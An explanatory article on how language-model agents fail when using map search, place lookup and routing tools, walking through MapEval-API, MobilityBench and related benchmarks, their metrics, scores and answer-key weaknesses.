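# How language model agents fail when they use map search, place lookup and routing tools

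## How a map agent answers a location question

A map agent is a language model that can send requests to a map service. People ask it things they would otherwise look up in Google Maps or Amap (a large Chinese map service), such as whether a museum opens on Sundays, which pharmacy is closest, or how long the walk to the station takes. A language model on its own can answer only from its training data, which goes out of date and may cover a small café in a small town poorly or not at all. An agent queries the map, reads the result, and repeats this until it has enough information to answer.

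A map agent consists of a backbone model, which produces text, and a scaffold, which is an ordinary program that runs around the model. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, carries out the requests the model writes, and adds the results to the model's input. The model can use the map only through these requests, known as tool calls. Each tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The full record of reasoning, calls and results on one question is a trajectory, and researchers read trajectories to find where an error began.

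### Five tools and one identifier

MapEval-API, part of the *MapEval* benchmark (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), has the simplest complete set of map tools to learn from. An agent has to answer its 300 multiple-choice questions using five tools, each a thin wrapper around a Google Maps service.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| PlaceSearch | a place name and an address | one place ID |
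| PlaceDetails | a place ID | address, coordinates, opening hours, rating |
| NearbySearch | a place ID, a type of place, a ranking order, a radius | a list of places around that point |
| TravelTime | two place IDs and a travel mode | duration and distance |
| Directions | two place IDs and a travel mode | the available routes |

A place ID is a string of characters that identifies one place in Google's database. A name can be ambiguous, since many towns share a name and a chain of shops may have hundreds of branches. In MapEval-API the last four tools accept a location only as a place ID, and only PlaceSearch turns a name into one, so almost every sequence of calls has to begin with PlaceSearch. One test question is about a traveller at a Tokyo hostel who wants to walk to four sights. The agent needs five place IDs before it can work out all the walking times.

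PlaceSearch sends the name and address to Google's text search, which returns a list of candidates. The tool passes only the top candidate's ID to the agent. The agent never sees the other candidates, and the ID doesn't show whether the match was close or doubtful.

Real maps change from week to week, so a fixed answer key would become outdated. Dihan and colleagues therefore built a replay sandbox. They stored the map service's responses, including details for more than 13,000 places, and replayed them to every agent.

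### Thought, action, observation

The agents in MapEval-API follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The prompt lays out a cycle in which the model writes a Thought about what it needs next, then an Action, and then stops. The scaffold runs the action and adds the result to the text under the label Observation. The model then uses the whole record so far to write the next Thought.

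The Action has to be a JSON object, JSON being a plain-text notation for structured data, with exactly two keys:

```
{
  "action": "PlaceDetails",
  "action_input": {"placeId": "ChIJGymPrIdFWBQRJCSloj8vDIE"}
}
```

The prompt allows one action per turn, either one of the five tool names or "Final Answer", so the model has to choose when to finish. Because the model sees each result before it picks the next step, it can change course when a search returns something odd. However, a single model has to extract the arguments from the question, make the calls in a workable order and interpret all the results, and an early mistake affects every later step.

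The format is also easy to break. The prompt ends with a reminder to respond with valid JSON every time, but the reminder can't guarantee that the model will do so. If the model leaves out a bracket, the scaffold may have nothing it can run.

### One question from start to finish

"Can I visit The Great Pyramid of Giza at 5:00 PM Saturday?" is a yes-or-no question, and one of the easier ones in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered it correctly with two tool calls.

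The model began with a plan to get the place ID and then use it to look up the opening hours. Even at this first step, it could have made a mistake by answering from memory, or by calling PlaceDetails immediately with the pyramid's name in place of the ID.

The agent called PlaceSearch with the name "The Great Pyramid of Giza" and a full address in the Giza Governorate. The user had given no address, and the model supplied one itself. This carries little risk for such a famous monument. But if the user had asked about a pharmacy chain in a mid-sized town, an address supplied by the model could steer the search to the wrong branch, and the agent would receive a valid ID for a place the user never meant.

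The service returned the ID shown above, which has 27 characters and no readable meaning. The model had to copy it exactly into its next call, and did. If it had dropped a character, the service would probably have rejected the request, making the mistake visible. But the service would have accepted the ID of a different place from earlier in the trajectory without an error.

PlaceDetails returned an address, coordinates, a rating of 4.6 from 27,048 ratings, and a line of opening hours for each day of the week. The model had to find Saturday's line, read 8:00 AM to 4:30 PM, and compare the closing time with 5:00 PM. All seven days have the same hours, so a model that read Monday's line by mistake would still have had the right hours.

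This question involved no travel. If the user had asked whether they could still get in after a late lunch in central Cairo, the agent would also have needed a second place, a travel mode and a duration, and would then have had to calculate whether the user would arrive in time. Each of these steps can introduce an error, so the answer can be wrong even when the agent has identified both places correctly.

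Every call also returned the requested information. When a search finds no match or a record has no opening hours, the model has to try something different or say that it cannot tell. Some of the agents that Dihan and colleagues tested instead repeated the same request until the scaffold reached its step limit and stopped them.

Finally, the model reasoned that 5:00 PM was after closing time and submitted option 2, "No". At this step, a model that has read the hours correctly can still submit the wrong option number or, when it writes free text, add a remark about ticket sales that no tool returned. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound, because an agent that guesses will be right about half the time.

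### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Formats built into the models have largely replaced hand-written action formats. MapEval's prompt matches the wording of an example prompt from LangChain, a software library for building agents. A later ready-made agent from the same library, *langgraph.prebuilt.createReactAgent*, relies instead on a model with built-in tool calling.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the native version in five steps. The developer's program sends the model a question and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call. The program runs the code for that tool and sends the output back. The model then writes its answer or asks for another call. This is essentially still the ReAct loop, but the call now arrives in a dedicated field, in a syntax the model has seen in training, so the program no longer has to extract it from prose. Each call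 has an identifier so that the program can match results to requests, and a model may issue several calls in one turn, so the five Tokyo searches could be sent together.

Every tool comes with a schema, a formal description of its arguments that specifies their types, which ones are required, and which values are legal. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema reliably, rather than on a best-effort basis. How much this helps depends on how restrictive the schema is. MapEval's tools accept any string as the travel mode and list the four sensible values only in the description, so a call with the mode "by train" would satisfy the schema. Google's current routing tool accepts only DRIVE, WALK, BICYCLE, or TRANSIT, so a validator can catch the same call before it reaches the map, though it can't check whether a valid mode is the one the user wanted.

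A model requests a tool through function calling, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect the model to tools from outside providers. When a map company runs an MCP server, any compatible scaffold can get a list of the server's tools, give their descriptions and schemas to the model, and forward the model's calls, so developers no longer have to write a separate wrapper for each service. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits.

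The version of the Model Context Protocol released that month also dropped sessions, so a server can no longer use the connection to link one call to the next. Any state that has to persist is passed as a handle, a string that one tool returns and a later tool accepts as an argument. The specification makes the model responsible for passing that string on. Place IDs have always worked this way, so accurate copying matters as much under the new protocol as it did in MapEval.

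### What Google offers agents in 2026

Google now sells map access designed for agents through *Maps Experience agent tools*, formerly Maps Grounding Lite. This is a set of six tools on an MCP server, which developers can also reach through ordinary web requests. One tool searches for places, another searches along a route, a third computes routes, and a fourth reports weather, air quality and pollen. The other two turn names or Google Maps links into place IDs. Google also has a separate product that builds map lookups into its Gemini models, and in March it announced a consumer feature called Ask Maps (Daniel, 2026, *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*).

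The six tools differ from MapEval's five in ways that change where errors can occur. None of them corresponds to PlaceDetails. To find opening hours, an agent includes them in the search text, as in "Google Store Mountain View opening hours", an example from Google's *MCP Reference*. The search returns an AI-generated prose summary and a list of the places it mentions. According to the place-search entry in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, each listed place has an ID, coordinates, links and an attribution, but no field for hours. The Giza question would thus take one call instead of two, and the agent would not need to copy an ID. But the agent would get the closing time from a sentence written by another model, with no table of hours to check it against.

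An agent no longer has to search for a place before requesting a route. The routing entry in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* accepts an address, a pair of coordinates or a place ID for each endpoint, and it discourages a separate search just to locate one. This fits OpenAI's general advice to combine functions that always run in sequence. Ambiguous place names, such as Springfield, are now resolved inside the routing call. The result contains a distance and a duration but no field naming the places the service used.

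Google's current routing tool doesn't return turn-by-turn steps. One MapEval question is about how many roundabouts a driver passes through between two mosques in Morocco, and an agent with only this tool would have no list of steps to count them from. The tool's instructions tell the model not to invent directions.

Google bills each request at either the Essentials or the Pro level, depending on the options in the call.

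| | Essentials | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Places per search | up to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Place information | core facts, such as address and opening hours | also review insights, menu highlights, atmosphere, how busy a place is |
| Route durations | without live traffic | with live traffic |
| Intermediate stops | up to 10 | 11 to 25 |
| Search along a route | not available | available |
| Free requests per month | 10,000 | 5,000 |
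| Price per 1,000 requests after that | $7 | $14 |

Volume discounts apply at higher use. A project can send at most 300 requests a minute to each of the search, routing and weather tools.

Some of these limits can make an answer wrong. MapEval includes a question about how many shopping malls lie within 500 metres of Berlin Cathedral. A search at the Pro level returns at most ten places, and the response provides no way to fetch more, so an agent that only counts the results will undercount when there are more than ten.

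The Pro options on the shared tools, including live traffic, are off by default, and the model turns them on through arguments in its calls. Google instructs the model to use live traffic only when a question mentions traffic, congestion or a traffic-adjusted arrival time. A user who asks at rush hour how long the drive to the airport takes, but doesn't mention traffic, may well get a duration that ignores jams, accidents and road closures, even though the call is valid and the tool worked as designed. Whether the answer misleads depends on how the model understood the question and whether it tells the user that traffic was left out.

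An agent's reply can be wrong even when the data it receives is correct. Google warns developers that the model's final response may not contain the exact information the server returned, and leaves them to verify the response.

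## How failures are detected and counted

Testers check an agent's reply against a correct answer, but on a live map that answer goes out of date. If two agents take the same test a week apart, the difference between their scores may come from changes to the map. An agent can also lose marks for problems with the live service itself. *DynSTEER* (2026), a paper on scoring agents stage by stage, gives downtime, changing schemas, network delays and rate limits as reasons to test on local tools.

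### Freezing the map

MapEval-API's replay sandbox answers only some requests from stored data. Besides the place details, Dihan and colleagues stored 1,142 travel times, 317 sets of directions and 481 nearby searches. Requests that match nothing in the store go to Google's live service, as do all PlaceSearch queries. The more an agent's requests differ from the annotators', the more its results depend on what Google returns that day.

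*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents nine Amap tools and answers every call from a store of recorded responses instead of the live service. The sandbox first converts coordinates and times to a standard form and looks for an exact match. If there is none, it uses the closest matching name or the nearest recorded point within a maximum distance. A call that still finds no match counts as a tool failure.

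These fallbacks can hide an agent's mistake. If the agent uses coordinates a street away from the right ones, the sandbox may return the response for the correct coordinates. A sensible search also counts against the agent if nobody recorded it. How often either happens is unknown.

*MapSatisfyBench* (2026) also uses a frozen map, with 22 simulated tools, but adds a program that plays the user and answers the agent's clarifying questions, which aren't allowed in MobilityBench.

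Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveGeo*, argue that a static map can't show whether an agent notices when a change has made its plan out of date. Their simulated world has a clock that advances as the agent acts, and scheduled events change traffic, weather and opening status. A restaurant the agent has already picked may become unavailable while another extends its hours. Zhou and colleagues fix the schedule in advance, so every agent meets the same changes and the test is repeatable.

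### What MobilityBench measures

MobilityBench contains 100,000 transcribed and anonymised requests that people spoke to Amap over six months. They cover more than 350 cities in 22 countries. Of these requests, 36.6% are simple lookups, 9.6% are questions that require finding a route first (such as a distance or an arrival time), 42.5% are ordinary route planning, and 11.3% are for routes with a preference (such as avoiding tolls).

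Song and colleagues ran their agents on 7,098 of these requests, chosen to balance 11 finer categories and to spread across cities. They had already removed requests that were ambiguous, incomplete, or had answers they couldn't check by running the tools. The scores therefore don't estimate how often an Amap user would get a bad answer, because rare kinds of request count for more than they do in real use and some of the hardest requests are missing.

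For each category, experts wrote down the shortest sequence of tool calls that resolves the request. Song and colleagues turned these sequences into programs, ran them on Amap, and kept the results as the reference. Five of their measures matter most here. In the formulas below, T_gold is the set of tools in the reference and T_pred is the set the agent used.

```
tool selection precision = mean over questions of |T_pred ∩ T_gold| / |T_pred|
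tool selection recall    = mean over questions of |T_pred ∩ T_gold| / |T_gold|
schema compliance        = mean over questions of (valid calls / all calls)
delivery rate            = questions with a complete answer / all questions
final pass rate          = questions whose answer meets every requirement / all questions
```

Precision falls when the agent uses tools it didn't need, and recall falls when it leaves out tools that the reference used. Both compare sets of tools, so five calls to one tool count once. A call is valid if it includes every required argument and each value is in a legal format and range. An answer counts as delivered only if the agent finished without an interruption or a tool failure. To pass, the answer must also meet every requirement, including those the user only implied.

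Here are three invented requests, scored by hand. The tool `poi_query` finds points of interest (POIs, or places listed on the map) by text, `nearby_poi_query` lists POIs around a location, and `driving_planning` computes a route.

| Request | Reference tools | What the agent does | Precision | Recall | Valid calls | Delivered | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from the station to the zoo without using highways | `poi_query`, `driving_planning` | Looks up both places, checks the weather, requests a route but leaves out the highway option | 2/3 | 2/2 | 4/4 | yes | no |
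| Is there a car park within 500 metres of the stadium? | `poi_query`, `nearby_poi_query` | Looks up the stadium, gives the radius as the word "near", stops when the call fails | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 | no | no |
| Which pharmacy is closest to the library? | `poi_query`, `nearby_poi_query` | Finds the library and the district's pharmacies by text search, compares coordinates, picks the right one | 1/1 | 1/2 | 2/2 | yes | yes |
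| **Score** | | | **88.9%** | **83.3%** | **83.3%** | **66.7%** | **33.3%** |

Seven of the eight calls (87.5%) were valid, but schema compliance is 83.3% because the formula averages within each question before averaging across questions. The zoo request has perfect recall and four valid calls, but the user still gets a route along a highway, a failure that only the final pass rate reflects. In the pharmacy request, the agent found the right pharmacy but lost half its recall because it took different steps from the experts.

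### The MobilityBench scores

Song and colleagues tested 11 backbone models, all from 2025, in two scaffolds, ReAct and plan-and-execute. In plan-and-execute, the model writes the whole plan before it carries anything out. They limited each agent to ten steps. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Precision (ReAct) | Recall (ReAct) | Schema compliance (ReAct) | Delivered (ReAct) | Passed (ReAct) | Delivered (plan-and-execute) | Passed (plan-and-execute) |
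|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.74 | 75.04 | 98.70 | 84.38 | 69.09 | 78.64 | 62.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 87.99 | 82.19 | 98.23 | 84.95 | 68.88 | 80.73 | 63.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.37 | 76.46 | 98.31 | 85.18 | 67.90 | 80.50 | 62.87 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.13 | 84.66 | 97.24 | 85.95 | 66.69 | 81.22 | 64.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.04 | 83.35 | 97.06 | 84.57 | 66.65 | 78.81 | 60.60 |
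| Qwen3-32B | 83.08 | 83.94 | 96.76 | 83.16 | 65.68 | 80.24 | 62.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.83 | 82.99 | 97.42 | 80.62 | 63.17 | 81.96 | 64.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.21 | 83.73 | 97.52 | 80.20 | 62.22 | 83.53 | 65.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.42 | 76.20 | 95.49 | 79.09 | 61.90 | 77.26 | 59.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.38 | 81.92 | 97.00 | 79.23 | 61.66 | 80.70 | 63.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.74 | 72.82 | 94.46 | 63.80 | 53.80 | 78.06 | 59.55 |

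With about 7,100 questions, a score near 69% has a margin of sampling error of about one point either way. The first two models are therefore practically tied, but the seven-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 is too large for sampling error to explain. Song and colleagues report their highest pass rate, 70.46%, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but on a smaller sample of 1,000 questions.

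Schema compliance is above 94% in every row, but the best ReAct agent fails on almost a third of the questions, so badly formed calls can't account for most of its failures.

### Missing answers and wrong answers

Gemini 3 Pro under ReAct gave a complete answer to 84.38% of the questions and a correct one to 69.09%. Roughly half of its failures were complete but wrong answers (15.29%, or about 1,085 questions). The rest were questions it left without a complete answer (15.62%, or about 1,109).

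A user who gets no route knows to open the map and look for one, but may well follow a complete route to the wrong destination. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong in 18% of the answers it delivered.

A higher delivery rate doesn't make the delivered answers more reliable. Qwen3-235B-A22B completed the most answers under ReAct, and 22% of them were wrong. The much smaller Qwen3-4B completed just 63.80%, but only 16% of those were wrong. It may have finished the easier questions and failed to complete the others.

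The subtraction assumes that both rates are shares of all 7,098 questions. Song and colleagues define the final pass rate in words, and this is the most natural reading of their definition. If the final pass rate were a share of delivered answers only, wrong answers would make up 26% of all questions and clearly outnumber missing answers. The sandbox may also have caused some of the missing answers, because a reasonable call counts as a tool failure if the sandbox has no recorded response for it.

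### MapEval-API scores from 2024 to 2026

MapEval-API is older, and its original scores are for models from 2024 and earlier. They are still useful because Dihan and colleagues also tested the same models on the same 300 questions in a second form, MapEval-Textual, which includes the necessary map data in the prompt.

| Model | Data supplied (%) | Data fetched with tools (%) | Difference (points) |
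|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.33 | 64.00 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.33 | 53.67 | −8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 63.33 | 48.67 | −14.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.33 | 43.33 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.67 | 41.67 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.33 | 39.67 | −18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.00 | 37.67 | −23.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.00 | 27.67 | −15.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.67 | 27.33 | −10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.33 | 27.00 | −20.3 |
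| GPT-4o mini | 51.00 | 23.00 | −28.0 |

Every model did worse when it had to fetch the data than when the data was supplied. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of twelve tests of geographic agents, puts the average loss at 16.5 points. That loss reflects both faulty tool calls and the added task of deciding which places and travel times mattered, which an annotator had already done in the supplied version. Even with the data supplied, the best models got a third of the questions wrong, and better retrieval alone wouldn't fix those errors.

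The human score of 86.67% is a weaker comparison than it seems, because Dihan and colleagues measured it on the version with the data supplied and reused it for the tool version. Nobody timed or scored people using the five tools. MapEval describes the score as the better result of two people, but *MapQaTor* (Dihan, Ali and Parvez, 2025), the paper on the software used to write the questions, gives it as the average of two. *MapQaTor* also reports that the two people could see the places on an embedded map, which the models could not.

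*Spatial-Agent* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest later score, 71.88%, using GPT-5 in its own scaffold. It left out the 20 questions that have no answer, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 64.00% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores by category allow a fairer comparison on the other 280 questions, of which GPT-5 answered about 201 correctly (72%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 181 (65%), and the human test-takers, who were given the data, 247 (88%). The gain over Claude is about seven points, but with so few questions, chance alone can move each score by more than five. The scaffold also changed along with the model, so the gain can't be attributed to GPT-5 alone.

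Nobody appears to have published a run of MapEval-API or MobilityBench with models from late 2026. The nearest recent evidence is LiveGeo, from November. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models 1,237 tasks in six cities, built mainly on Google's map data. The best agent succeeded on 38.0% of first attempts at identifying a place from clues and finding places that fit a description. When the simulated world changed during a task, performance was 70.3% lower in one setting and 79.3% lower in another than on the same tasks in an unchanging world. These tasks are harder than MapEval's and have no answer options, so the lower numbers don't mean that agents have become worse, but they do show that agents built on recent models can still fail at map questions.

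### Guessing, answer keys and graders

MapEval's questions have two to seven answer options, with an average of four. An agent that guessed at random would score at least 25% on average, because questions with fewer options raise the expected score more than questions with more options lower it. GPT-4o mini scored 23% as a ReAct agent, which can't be distinguished from guessing on 300 questions. An agent can also score below the guessing rate, because a run that ends without choosing an option scores zero.

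Guessing also inflates the higher scores. Suppose an agent knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so an agent that scores 64% would know the answer to only 52% of the questions.

Blind guessing is also too low a baseline, because a model can draw on training data about famous places and rule out implausible options. Bao and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini without tools, and it scored 32.23%. It answered about 90 of the 280 answerable questions correctly, against 68 for the original ReAct agent, so the map tools in that scaffold lowered this model's score. Bao and colleagues published a tool-free score only for GPT-4o mini, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's 71.88% came from the map rather than memory. Angelidis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Earth-Bench, a multiple-choice test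 on satellite data. A LLaMA-4 agent scored 44.9% although it got only 1.3% of its tool parameters right, and models without tools reached about 37%.

Removing the answer options prevents most guessing, but someone then has to judge free text. Dihan and colleagues tried this on the version with the data supplied, using o3-mini to grade answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grader accepted 55% of the answers to unanswerable questions, but the researchers read them and found about 80% correct. Because there are only 20 such questions, the grader rejected about five good answers, and correcting them would raise the overall score by less than two points. The bigger concern is that the researchers published no such check for the other 280 questions. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), which also uses a model to score open-ended geographic analyses, calls reliable rating of such answers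 an open problem.

The answer key can be wrong too. One of MapEval's published examples asks for a Monday schedule with three hours at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, a coffee break and an hour in Central Park. The data supplied with the question lists the museum's Monday hours as 10 AM to 5 PM, but the answer marked correct puts the museum visit from 3 to 6 PM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose that answer and was marked correct, even though its explanation quoted the 5 PM closing time before calling a visit until 6 PM possible. An agent that chose the only one of the four options within the museum's hours, a visit from 2 to 5 PM, would have been marked wrong.

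This is one question out of 300, and nobody has published an error rate for the whole answer key. The annotators initially agreed on 76% of the question-and-answer pairs, then settled the rest by discussion or dropped them. They also removed questions that were easy for most models. This makes the test better at separating models, but it also means that its scores, like MobilityBench's, don't estimate everyday failure rates.

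MobilityBench's reference tool sequences have a different weakness. They can give low recall to an agent that reached a valid answer with other tool calls, as with the invented pharmacy answer, which lost half its recall. The real scores also suggest this problem. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest pass rate under ReAct but the second-lowest recall, so either it often finds a valid shorter way or the reference lists tools that some questions don't need. DORA, which Angelidis and colleagues include in their re-analysis, provides more direct evidence. It tests agents on disaster-response tasks with satellite images and other map data. Its best agent gave the correct final answer 53.7% of the time, but its exact-match score against the reference sequence was only 35.6%, so many of its correct answers must have come from other sequences. Low recall is a reason to read the trajectory, but it doesn't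 by itself show that the agent failed.

### How errors add up along a chain

An agent that usually succeeds at each step can still often fail questions that need many steps. The Tokyo question from MapEval needs five place lookups, then perhaps four walking times and a final calculation. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the answer, the agent answers correctly with probability *p*ⁿ.

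| Success per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

If each step succeeded 98% of the time, the Tokyo question would fail almost one time in five. By the same arithmetic, at MobilityBench's schema compliance rate of 98.7% per call, about 6% of five-call chains would contain at least one call that violates the schema.

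The independence assumption is doubtful because errors tend to cluster. An obscure town or a badly worded request makes several steps harder at once. Clustering raises the overall score, since several errors in one question spoil only one answer. With five steps that are each 95% accurate, the share of questions with no errors can range from 75%, if no question has more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same 5% of questions. Assuming independence gives 77%, which is close to the worst case. For ten steps the range is 50% to 95%, and assuming independence gives 60%.

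Some errors are also harmless, such as reading the wrong day's hours for the Giza pyramid, and a ReAct agent can correct and retry a rejected call. The formula doesn't account for either, so it may make long chains look less reliable than they are.

A step may get harder the later it comes, because the record the model has to read grows longer. The results that Angelidis and colleagues collected don't fit a constant success rate per step. In GeoLLM-Engine, a test of agents that work with satellite data, success was 100% on tasks with one tool but between roughly 32% and 70% on tasks with ten, depending on the prompting method. A constant rate would have kept it at 100%. In DORA, the best of five agents trailed the reference sequence by 7 points on tasks with two or three calls, 22 points with four or five, 19 with six or seven, 34 with eight to ten, and 56 with eleven or more. Longer tasks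 are probably harder in other ways too, so not all of this decline comes from the number of steps.

A more direct way to measure what one step contributes is to correct that step and see how much the final score changes. DORA did this by giving three agents the correct order of tools in advance. Their exact match with the reference sequence rose by 26 to 29 points, but their final accuracy rose by only 1 to 4.

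## Choosing the wrong tool, or the right tools in the wrong order

After an agent understands a question, it still has to decide which tools to call and in what order. Suppose a user asks, "Which pharmacy within a ten-minute walk of my hotel is open at 9 p.m.?" The agent has to find the hotel, list the pharmacies around it, and look up their opening hours and walking times. It can go wrong in four ways.

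| Error | What the agent does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| No call | Names a pharmacy from memory | A shop that may have moved or closed down |
| Wrong tool | Requests driving times | A shop that is ten minutes away by car |
| Missing call | Never fetches the opening hours | A shop that may be shut |
| Wrong order | Picks the closest pharmacy, then checks its hours | "None is open", although the next one along is |

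Some ordering mistakes are easy to detect. In MapEval-API, an agent can't make a valid request for a place's details before it has the place ID. The mistake in the pharmacy example is harder to detect because every call is valid, so the service never reports an error.

Nobody appears to have counted all four errors for agents on a commercial map service. The closest figures come from *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on geographic information systems, the software professionals use to analyse map data. In 1,381 failed runs by six models, 28.3% lacked a required operation, 18.4% had the right operations in the wrong order, and 13.4% used an operation that sounded right but computed something else. Only 7.8% had a wrong parameter or formula. A run can count in more than one category. Angelidis and colleagues report that missed calls were also the most common problem in GeoLLM-Engine,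 the satellite-data test, where they made up 57% to 63% of the errors of GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old.

These percentages depend on how researchers define the errors. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) groups choosing an unsuitable tool with failing to call a necessary one, while *TOBench* (2026) separates them.

An agent can also call the right tool too few times. *EVGeoQA* (2026), which tests agents on finding charging stations for electric cars, attributes a significant portion of failures to agents that stopped exploring too early. MobilityBench's recall metric would miss this because it doesn't count repeated calls to the same tool.

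### Why map tools are easy to confuse

Map services offer several tools that take similar inputs and return related results. MapEval's TravelTime and Directions tools take the same inputs, and a route usually includes a duration, so either tool might answer a question about how long a drive takes. MobilityBench has two tools that search for places and four that compute routes, one each for driving, public transport, cycling and walking. Some toolsets have one tool that finds the nearest places in a straight line and another that finds them by road. The two can give very different answers if, for example, a hospital is across a river.

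Users often leave out the detail that determines which tool to use. One of MobilityBench's example questions, "How far is it from Hefei to Huangshan?", doesn't specify a travel mode, but the agent has to pick one of Amap's four routing tools, each for a different mode. Google's routing tool takes the mode as an argument, so the same misunderstanding would count as a wrong tool on Amap and a wrong argument on Google Maps.

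*MapAgent* (Hasan, Dihan et al., 2025) argues that many scaffolds make the problem worse by listing all their tools in one flat layer, so the model has to plan the whole answer and tell similar map tools apart at the same time. Its example is a short drive around Wellington.

### A round trip in Wellington

In one MapEval question, a driver goes from the Rydges hotel to Kelburn Park, then to Victoria University of Wellington, and back to the hotel. The options for the total journey time are 9, 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and the answer key lists 10.

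Hasan and colleagues compared their own scaffold, MapAgent, with two general-purpose ones, OctoTools and Chameleon. The available tools included the Route Tool, which finds a route from an origin to a destination, and the Trip Tool, which takes a starting point and a list of places and returns the travel times between all of them.

OctoTools called the Route Tool with the hotel as both origin and destination and the park and the university as stops, which is a sensible way to request a round trip. Hasan and colleagues say, however, that using the hotel as both origin and destination led to inaccurate information. The tool returned a single route of 1.9 km and 9 minutes.

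OctoTools then made nine more calls that had nothing to do with the question. One was about public transport in Rome, one about a trip from an ice rink, one about a drive in Melbourne, and six were about the same drive in Kolkata. These calls took extra time but didn't change the final answer of 9 minutes, which came from the first call.

Hasan and colleagues describe the nine calls as hallucinations. But the Melbourne drive has the same stops, in the same order, as one in another MapEval question, so text from other questions may have leaked into the agent's input. If so, the fault lay in the scaffold rather than in the model's choice of tools.

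Chameleon made a clearer selection error. Its plan used the Route Tool once, followed by two steps to write and check the answer. The tool returned a route from the hotel straight to the university, 7.6 km and 20 minutes long. In the next step the model wrote that it had no times for the legs to and from the park, but the plan included no further map calls. Chameleon reported that it couldn't answer the question.

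MapAgent used the Trip Tool and added three legs of 5, 4 and 1 minutes to get 10 minutes. The total matches the answer key, but the last leg is implausible. The tool gave the distance from the university back to the hotel as one metre, even though the addresses it returned put them in different suburbs.

In Chameleon's data, the same two points were 7.6 km apart, so the agents weren't all measuring the same trip. The difference between 9 and 10 minutes may come from where the map service placed the university, and the answer key may be based on the same one-metre leg. Chameleon's missing legs are therefore better evidence of a selection error than OctoTools' wrong answer. Hasan and colleagues also ran their comparisons on MapEval-API with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are now old models.

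Agents also make many errors when they choose the right tools. Hasan and colleagues report that MapAgent chose the wrong module in 1.33% of cases on MapEval-API and the wrong map tool in 0.76%, yet with GPT-3.5 Turbo it got about a third of the questions wrong. Bao and colleagues examined 68 wrong answers from their own agent on the same test and traced 45.6% to poor or incomplete data from the map service, 33.8% to search results that didn't match the request, and none to how the agent constructed its plan. Both scaffolds restrict the choices the model has to make, so a plain ReAct agent probably chooses the wrong tool more often.

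### Does good tool selection predict success?

MobilityBench has the broadest comparison of tool selection on a map service. The table shows each model's precision, which falls when it selects unneeded tools, and recall, which falls when it omits needed ones, under both scaffolds. Figures are percentages, and models are ordered by final pass rate under ReAct.

| Model | Precision (ReAct) | Precision (plan-and-execute) | Recall (ReAct) | Recall (plan-and-execute) |
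|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.74 | 85.12 | 75.04 | 64.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 87.99 | 83.83 | 82.19 | 75.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.37 | 85.44 | 76.46 | 68.13 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.13 | 84.59 | 84.66 | 73.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.04 | 82.91 | 83.35 | 68.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.08 | 84.25 | 83.94 | 69.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.83 | 84.63 | 82.99 | 78.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.21 | 84.76 | 83.73 | 76.53 |
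| GPT-5.2 | 82.42 | 81.12 | 76.20 | 75.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.38 | 84.61 | 81.92 | 73.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.74 | 81.64 | 72.82 | 69.20 |

Under ReAct, ranking the models by precision gives almost the same order as ranking them by final pass rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.96 for precision but only 0.15 for recall. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest pass rate with a recall of 75%, while Qwen3-235B-A22B has the highest recall and the fourth-highest pass rate. Under plan-and-execute, the correlations are 0.64 for precision and 0.54 for recall. With only 11 models, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

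The share of correctly formed calls also correlates with the ReAct pass rate (rank correlation 0.80), so high precision may be a sign that a model is better at using tools in general, rather than the cause of its success.

Comparing the two scaffolds also tests whether recall matters. When the models had to write the whole plan first, average recall dropped from 80% to 72%, but the average pass rate dropped by less than two points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost seven points of recall but passed more questions. This suggests that not every tool in the reference was essential.

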